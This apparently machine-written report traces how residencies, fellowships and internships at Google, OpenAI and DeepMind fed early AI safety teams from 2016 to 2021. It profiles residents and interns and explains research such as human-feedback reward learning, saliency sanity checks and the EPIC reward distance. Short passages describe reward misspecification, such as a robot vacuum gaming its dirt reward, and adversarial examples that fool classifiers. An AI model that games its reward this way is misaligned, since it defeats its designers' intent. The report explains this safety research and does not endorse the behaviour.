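# Residencies, scholar programs and internships as routes into the first AI safety teams, 2016–2021

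## The early safety teams, their jobs and the credentials they asked for

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Between 2016 and 2021, some of the labs building the most capable systems began to pay people to do it full time. While three of those labs, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, were staffing their first safety teams, they also ran residencies, apprenticeships, study stipends and internships for newcomers to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. These programs let some people without a doctorate or a publication record in the field start research at a leading lab.

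No published study seems to have followed the participants' careers. To learn which programs produced people who stayed in safety, readers have to piece those careers together from program pages, the author lists of papers, and participants' own professional pages.

### The teams and their work

DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, had a safety group by 2016. Business Insider reported that year that three research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, had joined it, but could not establish when it had formed. In the podcast interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike recalled that the team was very small when he applied and that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him. He still had few colleagues working on safety in March 2018. By November, DeepMind had at least two groups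 hiring engineers, according to *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide that the engineer Catherine Olsson wrote for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. One was Technical AGI Safety; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The other, Safe and Robust AI, worked on verifying how neural networks behave and making them harder to break.

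When Wiblin (2017) asked about OpenAI's safety team in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, OpenAI was a San Francisco nonprofit about eighteen months old, with a staff of about 55. The safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third person was due to join in a few weeks. Sixteen months later, in *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on the team. Ziegler said the team had about six people. At the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment group had seven members, not counting the people who studied the insides of models. Amodei, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google Brain in 2016, left then, as OpenAI (2020) announced in December. In 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic, a company organized around safety.

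Google had no team with "AI safety" in its name, but Google Brain, its original deep-learning research group, employed people whose work other labs would have called safety research. One of them was Chris Olah, who studied what neural networks compute internally and moved to OpenAI in late 2018. Because a newcomer at Google could do safety work without joining a safety team, it is harder to count safety careers by team membership.

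In 2018, Ortega and Maini sorted the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the first two with a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever. This is a specification problem, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. If the robot smashes a vase because its training included nothing like one, it has a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand how an AI system makes its decisions and can switch it off easily and safely when something goes wrong.

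OpenAI's safety team made specification its central concern. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues from the two labs published a method for learning a goal from human feedback:

1. An agent (a program that acts in a game or a simulated body) starts by behaving at random.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the better one.
3. A neural network learns to predict such choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward.
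4. The agent trains to earn more of that reward and produces new clips for the person to judge.

Amodei told Wiblin that about half an hour of clicking was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a scoring rule for. Learning Atari games took a few thousand judgments over about ten million time steps.

Robustness work included the study of adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier labels them differently. In interpretability, Olah's field, researchers try to explain why a network produces the output it does.

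### Scientists, engineers and the PhD

A research scientist chose the questions and led the projects, while a research engineer mainly built the systems and ran the experiments. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75 percent of the work was common to both jobs: writing models, running experiments, tuning and fixing bugs. Scientists also kept up with the literature and proposed new directions. Ziegler mostly implemented other people's ideas, though he often decided for himself which experiment to run next.

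The formal requirements for researchers and research engineers differed more than their work did. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that labs usually required a PhD for researchers, while research engineers did not strictly need one but had to code very well, understand machine learning and follow the research. Olsson listed the requirements for engineering posts on safety teams as a bachelor's degree in a technical subject, or comparable experience, and enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. Some posts also required experience implementing and debugging learning algorithms, but in late 2018 OpenAI's safety team wanted a general software engineer, with or without machine-learning experience, for tasks such as building a website to collect human judgments and making experiments run faster.

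Jobs of this kind existed because part of the field had turned to experiments. Much of the earlier safety research was mathematics and formal logic, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley specialized in. Leike thought people doing that work would usually have a PhD in something like logic. In 2016, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and three co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". Amodei reasoned that people easily fool themselves with long arguments about future systems, so they should find a small present-day version of a problem and test ideas on that. Leike also moved from theory, at Oxford, to experiments, at DeepMind.

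Experiments need many people. Leike and his co-authors found a failure in the human-feedback method that occurred when people stopped giving judgments partway through training. The agent reached situations the reward network had never seen, and the network kept assigning wrong rewards with high confidence. Finding this failure required building and running the whole system. Ziegler thought his own arrival had freed Christiano and another scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to spend more time on conceptual work.

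The people doing the hiring thought they had kept their standards. Amodei said that OpenAI did not accept weaker machine-learning skills from applicants because they were interested in safety, and that someone without the usual education, such as Olah, who has no degree, had to prove more than other applicants did. Leike said DeepMind's safety team had the greatest shortage of people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience. Olsson thought engineers could already work on some questions, but that people who had shown they could do original work were still needed for questions where researchers had not yet agreed on what progress would look like.

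But Leike also said that he cared about the set of research skills a PhD represents, not the PhD itself. He named the Google Brain Residency as another way to acquire similar skills. Amodei recommended the same residency to people who were early in their careers or came from another field. On this view, a program could substitute for a doctorate if it taught those skills and gave a lab a way to see them.

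Engineering posts still don't require a PhD. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software or machine learning. DeepMind (2026) requires five years of software development for an engineer working on safeguards, and prefers a PhD or conference papers. A new graduate with no work experience would not meet either minimum.

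### Three groups of entrants, four kinds of route

"Standard ML credentials" means a PhD in machine learning, finished or under way, or first-author papers at the field's main conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of DeepMind's three recruits in 2016, Leike and Ortega had doctorates in machine learning. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. Because her doctorate was not in machine learning, she meets the definition only if she had a first-author paper at one of the main conferences.

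Some people without these credentials had trained in other sciences. Amodei, for example, did a physics PhD on models of the brain and worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before joining Google. He thought skills from neighboring fields transferred fairly easily, but saw little reason for a student who already wanted to do machine learning to take a PhD in anything else. Others were software engineers, who could build large systems but often lacked research experience.

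The remaining group was students partway through a degree. In *Team update*, Tang and Clark listed seven former interns who had joined OpenAI full-time, including Christiano, Olsson and Prafulla Dhariwal. An earlier *Team update* from OpenAI had introduced Christiano as a PhD student at Berkeley and Dhariwal as an undergraduate at MIT. Machine-learning PhD students already hold the standard credentials under the definition above, so hiring them after an internship is weak evidence that a lab was starting to hire outsiders.

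The routes differed in what they offered:

| Route | Who paid | Length | Place on a research team | Job afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency, such as the Google Brain Residency | The lab | Usually six or twelve months | Yes | Possible |
| Apprenticeship: OpenAI Fellows | OpenAI | Six months | Yes | Possible |
| Stipend: OpenAI Scholars | OpenAI | A few months | No: a mentor and a project of one's own | Possible, by applying |
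| Safety internship | Usually the lab | A few months, usually during a degree | Yes, or work with one researcher | Possible |

A participant has "converted" if they take a permanent job at the lab that ran the program. Conversion is a poor measure of a program's value to safety, because a resident could leave for a safety team elsewhere. Amodei said that several Brain residents had applied to OpenAI or other labs by mid-2017. This report compares all four routes with direct hiring, in which a lab takes on someone who has studied alone, without a program.

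Internships ran throughout the period. The other programs started and stopped as the teams changed around them:

| Year | Programs | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google starts the Brain Residency | DeepMind hires Krakovna, Leike and Ortega; Amodei joins OpenAI |
| 2017 | The Brain Residency continues | OpenAI and DeepMind publish their human-feedback method |
| 2018 | OpenAI starts Fellows and Scholars; Google's program now goes by the name Google AI Residency | Olah moves to OpenAI |
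| 2020 | Scholars continues | Amodei leaves OpenAI |
| 2021 | Scholars ends; OpenAI starts its own Residency | Anthropic opens |

### Who counts as a lasting safety researcher

In this comparison of routes, safety work means research on alignment, human feedback, oversight, interpretability, robustness, dangerous-capability evaluation and misuse, whatever the team is called. Olsson warned Wiblin and Harris that people who looked only for teams with "safety" in the name would miss important problems and good mentors. A count based on team names would likewise miss people who did safety work on other teams.

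Three questions then apply to each participant, with the clock starting on the day the person enters the program:

- Did the person do safety work during the program?
- Did the person do safety work within two years?
- Was safety work the person's main work after five years?

Someone counts as a lasting safety researcher if the answer to the five-year question is yes. The earlier answers help show how much credit the route deserves. An internship probably deserves some credit if the person did safety work during it and never stopped, but little if they first worked on safety four years later.

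Ana, an invented physicist, enters a twelve-month residency in July 2017 and spends it on image generation, so she does not count as doing safety work during the program. In January 2019, eighteen months after entering, she joins a safety team at another lab as a research engineer and runs human-feedback experiments, so she counts as having moved into safety within two years. In July 2022 she works on interpretability at a third company. She counts as a lasting safety researcher, although she never converted to a permanent job at the first lab and did no safety work as a resident. She would not count as one if she had moved in 2021 to making large models train faster, even if her employer and job title had stayed the same.

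That last variation is the most common borderline case. Anthropic employs many people who train models, build infrastructure or sell products, and some of them took the job because they care about safety. General model training there does not count as safety work unless a person's papers or job description show research on one of the listed subjects. The definition also excludes policy research, even when it closely concerns AI risk, but it includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities, even when the results go to a government. It covers managing a safety research team but not running a whole company.

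Work on human feedback is harder to classify. In 2017 it was a safety team's research project, and it later became a routine step in making commercial chatbots. This report counts research on how to gather feedback or how it fails, but not routine product tuning, and a job title alone is often not enough to tell which one a person did. If no page published by the person or an employer makes this clear, the report leaves that person out of the counts, because recording a "no" would make a route look worse just because its alumni have sparse web pages.

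## The Google Brain Residency, from 2016

The Google Brain Residency was the earliest of these programs, and both Leike and Amodei pointed newcomers toward it. Google launched it in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016 (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). Jeff Dean led Google Brain, and Leslie Phillips managed the residency. Google designed the program to train machine-learning researchers in general, so residents who worked on safety did so because they had chosen a safety project.

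### Admission

Applicants needed at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, or equivalent practical experience. In *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Dean (2017) also asked for evidence that applicants could program, preferably in Python or C++, and had taken the prerequisite courses. He did not ask for publications. In a leaflet for the following year's class, Google (2017) welcomed researchers from other fields and people with "limited research experience but a strong desire to do more".

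Applications for the second class opened in September 2016 and closed in January 2017. Interviews began in February, Google promised answers by April, and the program started in July. Julius Adebayo, who joined that class, told Google (2017) that the interviews had a coding part and a research part. He knew the coding format from earlier software interviews at a whiteboard. For the research part, he studied several deep-learning papers and reviewed his own past research so that he could explain it well. His interviewers discussed some of the papers with him at length. Applicants with no past research were eligible, but they would have had a harder time in the interviews.

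They would also have faced a lot of competition. *The Google Brain Team* (Dean, 2017) reports that Google chose the first 27 residents from more than 2,200 applicants, about one in 80. The team hosted 46 student interns that same year, mostly PhD students already training as researchers, so even at its start the residency was a smaller route into Google Brain than the internships. Google does not seem to have published applicant numbers for any later class.

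Residents earned a base salary and a bonus, plus relocation money if they had to move, according to the call for the 2018 class, which the technology site TechCity reposted. The call described the salary as competitive but gave no figure. Google also sponsored visas for eligible applicants.

Profiles of seven members of the second class give some idea of who got in. Six come from the program page Google published around 2018, and the seventh from Adebayo's interview.

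| Resident | Before the residency | Research as a resident | On a safety subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julius Adebayo | Mechanical engineering degree, master's degrees in computer science and technology policy, a startup | Testing methods that explain neural networks | Yes |
| Jacob Buckman | Master's in computer science at Carnegie Mellon | Resisting adversarial examples, generating text and images, language modeling | Partly |
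| Ishaan Gulrajani | Left college for a startup, then worked as a deep-learning researcher in Montreal | Learning from unlabeled data | No |
| Sara Hooker | Several years in industry, taught a machine-learning course in Nairobi | Transparency, security and privacy of algorithms | Partly |
| Harini Kannan | Bachelor's and master's in computer science at MIT | Not stated | Unknown |
| Kathryn Rough | Doctorate in epidemiology, research on drug safety | Deep learning for medicine | No |
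| Sam Smith | Doctorate in theoretical physics, a medical chatbot startup | How networks train | No |

None of the seven mentioned a doctorate in machine learning, so Google was admitting people whom a lab with a PhD requirement would have turned away. But few of them were beginners. Rough and Smith already had research doctorates, Gulrajani had held a research job in the field, and Adebayo, Buckman and Kannan had master's degrees in closely related subjects. Melody Guan, a member of the first class, had less relevant experience. She had studied statistics, physics and chemistry, and said in *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) that the residency was her first exposure to both deep learning and "serious programming".

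### A resident's year

Google compared the program to a year of a master's or PhD in deep learning. New residents spent two weeks on company orientation and introductory classes, then had a week to finish a short project. Meanwhile, they met people on the research teams and chose longer projects from a list of proposals or their own ideas. A resident's mentor depended on the project and changed as projects began and ended. Residents could have more than one mentor at a time.

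One member of the first class was a software engineer from Brooklyn with little machine learning experience, who arrived wanting to turn old films into sharp, full-color video. The engineer began with enlarging small images. A network trained to minimize the average error per pixel tends to produce a blur, because it outputs the average of all the plausible enlargements. The engineer therefore used a model that generates an image one pixel at a time, with each choice depending on the pixels before it.

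The first attempts, on large and varied photographs, were too ambitious. Generating an image much bigger than 64 by 64 pixels could take hours. The engineer narrowed the problem to faces and bedrooms, tried different ways of splitting the training across machines, and ran hundreds of configurations. The usual measure of quality didn't help, because the blurry images were closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than the sharp ones that plainly looked better. In the end the engineer and the project's other researchers paid people to judge which images looked more real, and published the result.

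A second project, on coloring black-and-white photographs, went better because a colleague had noticed that the color in a picture can be stored very coarsely without anyone seeing the difference. The model then only had to predict a grid of 28 by 28 colors. Several side projects failed, including a network meant to recognize prime numbers, which learned little more than that a number ending in zero isn't prime. After a year the engineer still found models very hard to build, train and debug, and blamed much of this on inexperience.

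Neither project was safety work, but the engineer had practiced much of what Leike meant by the research skills a PhD represents: narrowing a question until it can be answered, finding a measure that tracks what one cares about, and dropping ideas that don't work. The engineer could also consult experienced researchers and use almost unlimited computing power, which someone studying alone would not have been able to do.

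The first class of residents submitted 21 papers to conferences in its first seven months. Metz and Liu reported that by July 2017 the class had published more than 30 papers and had 18 more under review. Two months later, *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017) put the number of accepted papers at more than 40.

Dean and Phillips listed 14 papers that the first class had submitted to ICLR, and a resident was the first author of nine of them. A first-author paper at a main conference such as ICLR is a standard ML credential, so a person could enter the residency without one and leave with one a year later. Nearly all the papers had senior Google researchers as co-authors, so they don't show how independent the residents had become.

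### Growth and a quiet end

The second class had 35 members according to Metz and Liu, and 36 according to Dean. By December 2017, Google had renamed the program the Google AI Residency and opened it to research teams outside Google Brain. The 2018 class was the first that Google spread across its offices worldwide (Google, 2018). *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reports that the program had grown to nearly 100 residents in nine locations by late 2019, and that future residents would be able to extend their stay from 12 months to 18.

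In the same announcement, Google (2019) invited applications for a fifth class. Opportunities for Africans, a site that lists jobs and scholarships, reposted the call, which gave a deadline of December 19, 2019, and a start date between June and October 2020. If that class started on time, its members would have finished between June 2021 and April 2022, depending on when they began and whether they extended their residencies.

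It appears to have been the last class, but Google does not seem to have announced that the program was ending or explained why. There is little other evidence. A volunteer's list of residencies, ankitshah009's *All about AI residency*, includes programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia for 2022 but none at Google. The AI Residency is easy to confuse with Google's Engineering Residency, a separate program for entry-level engineers from underrepresented backgrounds. The end of that program is better documented, and Reuters covered it in June 2021 in *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (2021). Participants had complained that the Engineering Residency paid them unfairly, but this does not explain what happened to the AI Residency.

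### Safety projects without a safety team

In November 2018, Google's AI research division had no team called a safety team, but it had people working on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback, according to Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours. She worked there, though not as a resident, on a team led by Ian Goodfellow that studied adversarial machine learning. That field covers attacks on models and training methods in which one model competes against another.

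Google did call some of its research "safety". In his review of 2016, Dean included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in that category, along with methods for keeping a model from revealing the private data it had learned from. This report doesn't count that kind of privacy research as safety work, so a resident who worked only on privacy would not count. Dean's worries were mostly about the near term. According to ACS's *Why AI needs diversity*, he said in a 2016 question-and-answer session that he did not fear an "AI apocalypse" but was concerned about "AI safety and policy".

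Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind and OpenAI concentrated on general-purpose agents, while Google Brain did basic research on anything machine learning might be useful for. A resident at Brain who worried about how people would control a very capable agent could find a mentor for part of that problem, such as why networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, but it was probably harder to find one for the whole problem. Olsson's guide advised applicants to find out what a company's researchers studied, and not to write "value alignment" on an application to a company where nobody worked on it.

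The freedom to propose a project was therefore most useful to residents who arrived knowing what they wanted to work on. Adebayo, for example, told Google that he was interested in research that could guarantee that machine learning is safe and reliable in the real world. He also said he had come to deep learning as a skeptic, because its models have so many adjustable parameters that they can fit almost anything. He found colleagues at Brain who were working on the security, bias and stability of neural networks, and spent his time there testing methods for explaining them. Residents without an interest in safety could just as easily spend the year on image generation or translation, and many did.

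Google residents had no safety team on which they could hope for a permanent job, so those who wanted to stay in safety had to join a general research team and keep choosing safety projects, or move to another lab. This may be why Olsson's guide mentioned the residency last among several ways to get experience, alongside similar one-year programs at OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft.

### What residents found

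Safety was a small part of what residents published. Only one of the first class's 14 ICLR submissions was clearly about safety. It was a paper on making language models intelligible, which Justin Gilmer wrote with researchers who were not residents. Residents also had two papers at a 2016 workshop on "adversarial training", but both were about generating realistic images by training one network to fool another (generative adversarial networks), not about protecting models from attack.

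Adebayo's project led to the clearest example of safety research by a resident. He and his co-authors published it as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might light up the dog's ears. People had mostly judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and his colleagues tested whether the maps had anything to do with what the network had learned, in two ways:

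1. They replaced the network's trained weights, the numbers it acquires in training, with random ones and drew the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the trained network should now look different.
2. They trained a network on images whose labels they had shuffled at random. Such a network can memorize its training images but can only guess at new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

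Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many methods drew a convincing outline of a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels and could do no better than chance. An engineer who used such a map to check a model might see little more than the edges in the picture.

Later researchers objected that the result depends on the images, because a lone digit on a blank background gives every method the same obvious thing to highlight. When they repeated the test on images that combined several objects, some methods that had failed, including guided backpropagation, passed, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). So failing the original test does not prove that a method is useless. Whichever methods pass, a plausible picture is still not evidence of a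 correct explanation. Other researchers have since extended the tests from networks that label whole images to networks that locate objects within them.

In another interpretability paper, Gilmer, Maithra Raghu and two others developed SVCCA, a method for comparing what two neural networks have learned. Google lists it among the residency's papers for 2017. Such comparisons are difficult because neurons in different networks don't correspond to each other, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains. For example, two networks might each have two neurons, one responding to fur and one to wheels, but in opposite positions. Comparing the first neuron in each network, and then the second, would suggest that the networks had learned different things.

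SVCCA avoids this by comparing combinations of neurons. Researchers run the same images through both networks and record how strongly every neuron responds, which gives a table for each network, X and Y. They first discard the directions in which the responses hardly vary, since these are mostly noise. Then they find the weights a and b that make the combined responses Xa and Yb as correlated as possible, set that pair aside, and repeat. The average of these correlations measures how similar the networks are. In the fur-and-wheels example it would be 1, the highest score.

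The same method can compare a network with itself at different points in training. Gilmer and his co-authors found that the layers nearest the input settled into their final form first, and suggested saving computation by freezing those layers early. The paper is therefore partly about training networks with less computation, and only the part about understanding them counts as safety work. The method ignores any linear transformation, so it misses differences in how strongly a network responds to each feature, a weakness that later researchers tried to fix. A later measure, centered kernel alignment, ignores rotations and overall scale but detects when one feature is stretched relative to another.

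Google credited several robustness papers to residents without saying which authors were residents. The most striking, from the second class, was *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Researchers already knew that an adversarial example made to fool one image classifier often fools others, and this team tested whether such images could also fool people. They built images that misled many different models, adjusted the models' input to resemble the first stages of human vision, and showed the images to people very briefly. The alterations influenced which label people chose. The result applies only to people who have no time to look properly, so it does not show that humans share the weakness in ordinary life. It suggests that some of these alterations exploit features that both brains and networks use, rather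 than quirks of one model.

Another paper from that class dealt with robots that learn by trial and error. A robot that knocks itself over has to wait for a person to set it upright before it can try again. The researchers trained the robot on two skills at once, doing the task and returning to its starting position. When the robot's estimate of its chances of getting back fell too low, it abandoned the attempt. This reduced the number of times a person had to step in. The method is an early version of avoiding actions that cannot be undone, a safety idea that also applies outside robotics.

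The third class worked on detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. One obvious method, training a second model to estimate how probable each input is and flagging the improbable ones, often fails because most of an image is background. A picture of an unfamiliar object on a familiar plain background can get a high probability. The residents and their co-authors trained another model to capture only the background, and used the ratio of the two probabilities. This largely cancels out the background and leaves the part of the image that matters. They also built a test from bacterial DNA, in which a program has to identify sequences from species that were not in its training data.

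How much such work contributes to the safety of powerful AI is debatable. Olsson, who worked on adversarial examples herself, told Wiblin and Harris that it was very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by changing every pixel slightly. She valued the problem as a simple case that could help researchers clarify their ideas, since it showed that networks were not learning the concepts people hoped they would. On that view, the residency's robustness papers were early practice on a problem that would matter more later. This report still counts them as safety work because it defines such work by its subject, not by how much the results turned out to matter.

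### Where the residents went

When the first class finished, many of its members stayed at Google Brain as full-time employees, and others began PhDs in machine learning at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. Metz and Liu, who reported this and had both taken jobs at Google themselves, did not give numbers for either group. Guan had planned to do a PhD in statistics but enrolled in computer science at Stanford instead. Two years later Meckley reported, also without numbers, that many alumni had become full-time Google researchers and others had gone into PhD programs, academia, nonprofits and industry.

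For some residents, the residency was a way into a PhD, which makes it harder to judge as a substitute for one. If a former resident joined a safety team after a five-year PhD at Stanford, much of the credit would belong to the doctorate.

Google's posts and profiles identify 20 of the 27 members of the first class and at least seven of the second, for a total of at least 27 of the roughly 62 people in both classes. Three of those identified (Gilmer, Adebayo and Buckman) did safety work during the program. Hooker probably did too, since algorithm transparency was one of her stated subjects. Three in 27 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all residents who worked on safety, because Google chose whom to profile, and the robustness papers that it credited to unnamed residents suggest that there were others.

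Much less is confirmed about what the residents did later. Only Guan, Metz and Liu, about 5 percent of the two classes, have a first destination on record in these posts, and none of the three destinations was specifically a safety job. Azalia Mirhoseini was in the first class, but her papers as a resident were about building very large networks and dividing them efficiently among processors. It is unconfirmed whether safety was the main work of Mirhoseini, Gilmer or Adebayo five years after they entered. Stanislav Fort and C. Daniel Freeman are two other possible cases, but their residencies are also unconfirmed.

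No Google resident has a confirmed five-year outcome, so none can yet be counted as a lasting safety researcher or as having left the field. A few confirmed careers would still not give a rate for the whole program, because Google has not published the total number of residents across all five classes.

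## Internships with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2016–2021

DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, unlike Google, and an intern at either lab could spend three to five months with someone whose whole job was safety. But both labs aimed their internships mainly at students, and OpenAI favored students who already had research to show.

### Who could apply

OpenAI recruited interns for the whole lab, not for its safety team in particular. In October 2018, it invited applications for three-month summer internships starting in May 2019. Interns would join one of its teams, contribute to large projects such as robotics, and do their own research. Applicants had to be in the final year of a PhD or an undergraduate degree. They also had to be available for work within a year of finishing the internship, which suggests OpenAI saw its interns as possible employees.

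OpenAI also wanted "a strong body of scientific work, especially first-author papers", significant contributions to open-source machine-learning software, and strong engineering skills. Few undergraduates have a body of scientific work, so most eligible ones would have struggled to compete with PhD students. OpenAI interviewed applicants by phone and on site.

The same announcement covered the Fellows program, which OpenAI (2018) had designed for people without a formal background in AI. OpenAI told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. Taken literally, these rules meant that a physicist in the third year of a five-year PhD, for example, could not become a Fellow before finishing the degree or an intern before the final year.

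DeepMind's rules are harder to establish, because no advertisement for a safety internship there between 2016 and 2021 seems to have survived. The closest substitute is a later advertisement, DeepMind's *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*. Applicants had to be studying for a PhD in a technical field and be free for 16 to 20 weeks. DeepMind did not ask for publications. Interns would work with research scientists to find ways AI systems might fail and to develop safeguards.

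DeepMind's general research internship was open to a narrower range of applicants than the safety team's. *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (London)* required proven research ability and enrollment in a PhD program centered on machine learning, AI, the theory of computation or a related field. A doctoral student in chemistry could therefore apply to the safety team but probably not for the general internship. Undergraduates could apply for a software engineering internship that Google DeepMind advertised in 2022, but it was not a safety post.

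These later rules may not describe what DeepMind did before 2021. At least one person interned there in 2020 or 2021 with only a bachelor's degree.

Beginners had an easier way in at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. It offered paid AI safety internships in 2018 and called previous research experience desirable but did not require it. Jan Leike, who had worked there before joining DeepMind, told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that newcomers could test whether research suited them through a university project or an internship. He recommended Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal, to people not yet ready for DeepMind.

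### Four confirmed interns

Four people's internships can be confirmed from their own pages or papers. Gleave and Hubinger list theirs on their CVs, Nanda mentions his in *About Me*, and a footnote to Reddy's paper records that he did the work as an intern.

| Intern | Lab and dates | Position on entering | Supervisor or collaborators, and project | Latest confirmed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | DeepMind, May–October 2019 | PhD student in AI at UC Berkeley | Jan Leike; comparing reward functions | CEO of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research |
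| Adam Gleave, second internship | DeepMind, January–May 2021 | Same PhD | Geoffrey Irving; uncertainty in reward models for language | As above |
| Siddharth Reddy | DeepMind, by December 2019 | Researcher at UC Berkeley | Jan Leike and Shane Legg; learning goals from imagined behavior | Unconfirmed |
| Evan Hubinger | OpenAI, June–September 2019 | New graduate in mathematics and computer science | Paul Christiano; theory of alignment | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
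| Neel Nanda | DeepMind, 2020 or 2021 | New graduate in pure mathematics | Not stated | Runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team |

Ryan Carey, David Krueger and Elizabeth Barnes may also have interned at DeepMind, and Smitha Milli at OpenAI, but these internships are unconfirmed. DeepMind researchers thanked Barnes for detailed feedback in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), their plan for work on AI that learns goals from people. They also thanked dozens of others, many from outside DeepMind, so this does not show that she was an intern.

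Two of the four confirmed interns had no standard ML credentials. Hubinger had a bachelor's degree and a first-author safety paper that had not been published at a main conference. Nanda's degree was in pure mathematics, and he had spent his summers interning in quantitative finance. Gleave was two years into a PhD in AI. Reddy almost certainly had the credentials too, since he was doing ML research at Berkeley and had been first author of a 2018 paper.

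None of the four seems to have gone straight from an internship to a permanent job at the same lab. Gleave returned to his PhD both times, and Hubinger joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nanda took a permanent job at DeepMind in 2022, after working at Anthropic and then on his own. He counts as a conversion, though the internship may have had little to do with his hiring.

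Three of these interns, Hubinger, Nanda and Gleave, count as lasting safety researchers. Hubinger and Nanda are clear cases. Gleave is less clear because he runs FAR.AI, and running a whole company does not in itself count as safety work. He counts because FAR.AI exists to do safety research, he describes his job as setting the research agenda and managing the technical staff, and he lists six papers dated 2024 on subjects such as robustness and interpretability. Reddy is not counted because his later work is unconfirmed.

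The three confirmed cases were all successes, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people who became prominent in safety are easier to trace than people who left it, and neither lab seems to have published how many safety interns it took. The cases also cluster around 2019 to 2021, so they provide almost no information about the first years.

### Checking a learned reward

Gleave's first internship addressed a weakness in the 2017 human-feedback method. Before relying on an agent trained this way, people need to know whether the reward network has learned what they want.

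Researchers usually checked a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this check can mislead in two ways. The agent may fail to learn, which makes a good reward look bad, or it may behave well for now although the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A and passes the check. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

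They therefore looked for a way to compare two reward functions directly. A reward function assigns a number to each move an agent makes from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Comparing these numbers one by one does not work, because very different numbers can make the same behavior optimal. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best course of action.

It also stays the same under "potential shaping", in which each state gets a score Φ and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over a long sequence of moves, the extra rewards cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so they don't favor one route over another.

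The distance that Gleave and his co-authors devised, called EPIC, ignores both kinds of difference:

1. It removes any shaping from each reward function R by computing an adjusted reward, R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. S, A and S′ are a randomly chosen state, action and next state, and E means the average over those choices. Any shaping in the first term comes back with the opposite sign in the average and disappears.
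2. It takes a large sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation is unaffected by doubling.
3. It converts the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, and exactly opposed rewards are at distance 1.

In an example on a grid of nine squares, one reward function gave the agent a reward only for reaching the goal, and another also rewarded it for getting closer. They looked different, but the EPIC distance between them was 0. Two other reward functions favored the same route as long as every move succeeded, so watching an agent would not have told them apart. On a slippery grid, where moves could fail, one of them favored a detour away from a penalized "cliff". The EPIC distance between these two was 0.27.

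A harder test used a maze in which the agent had to get around a wall. Four methods each learned a reward from examples labeled by a program with access to the true reward. The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. They then trained agents on each learned reward and scored them by the true reward, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved. Scores nearer zero are better.

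| Reward the agent trained on | EPIC distance from true reward | Score, original maze | Score, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical ratings | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons, as in the 2017 method | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
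| "Mirage", a deliberate trap | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

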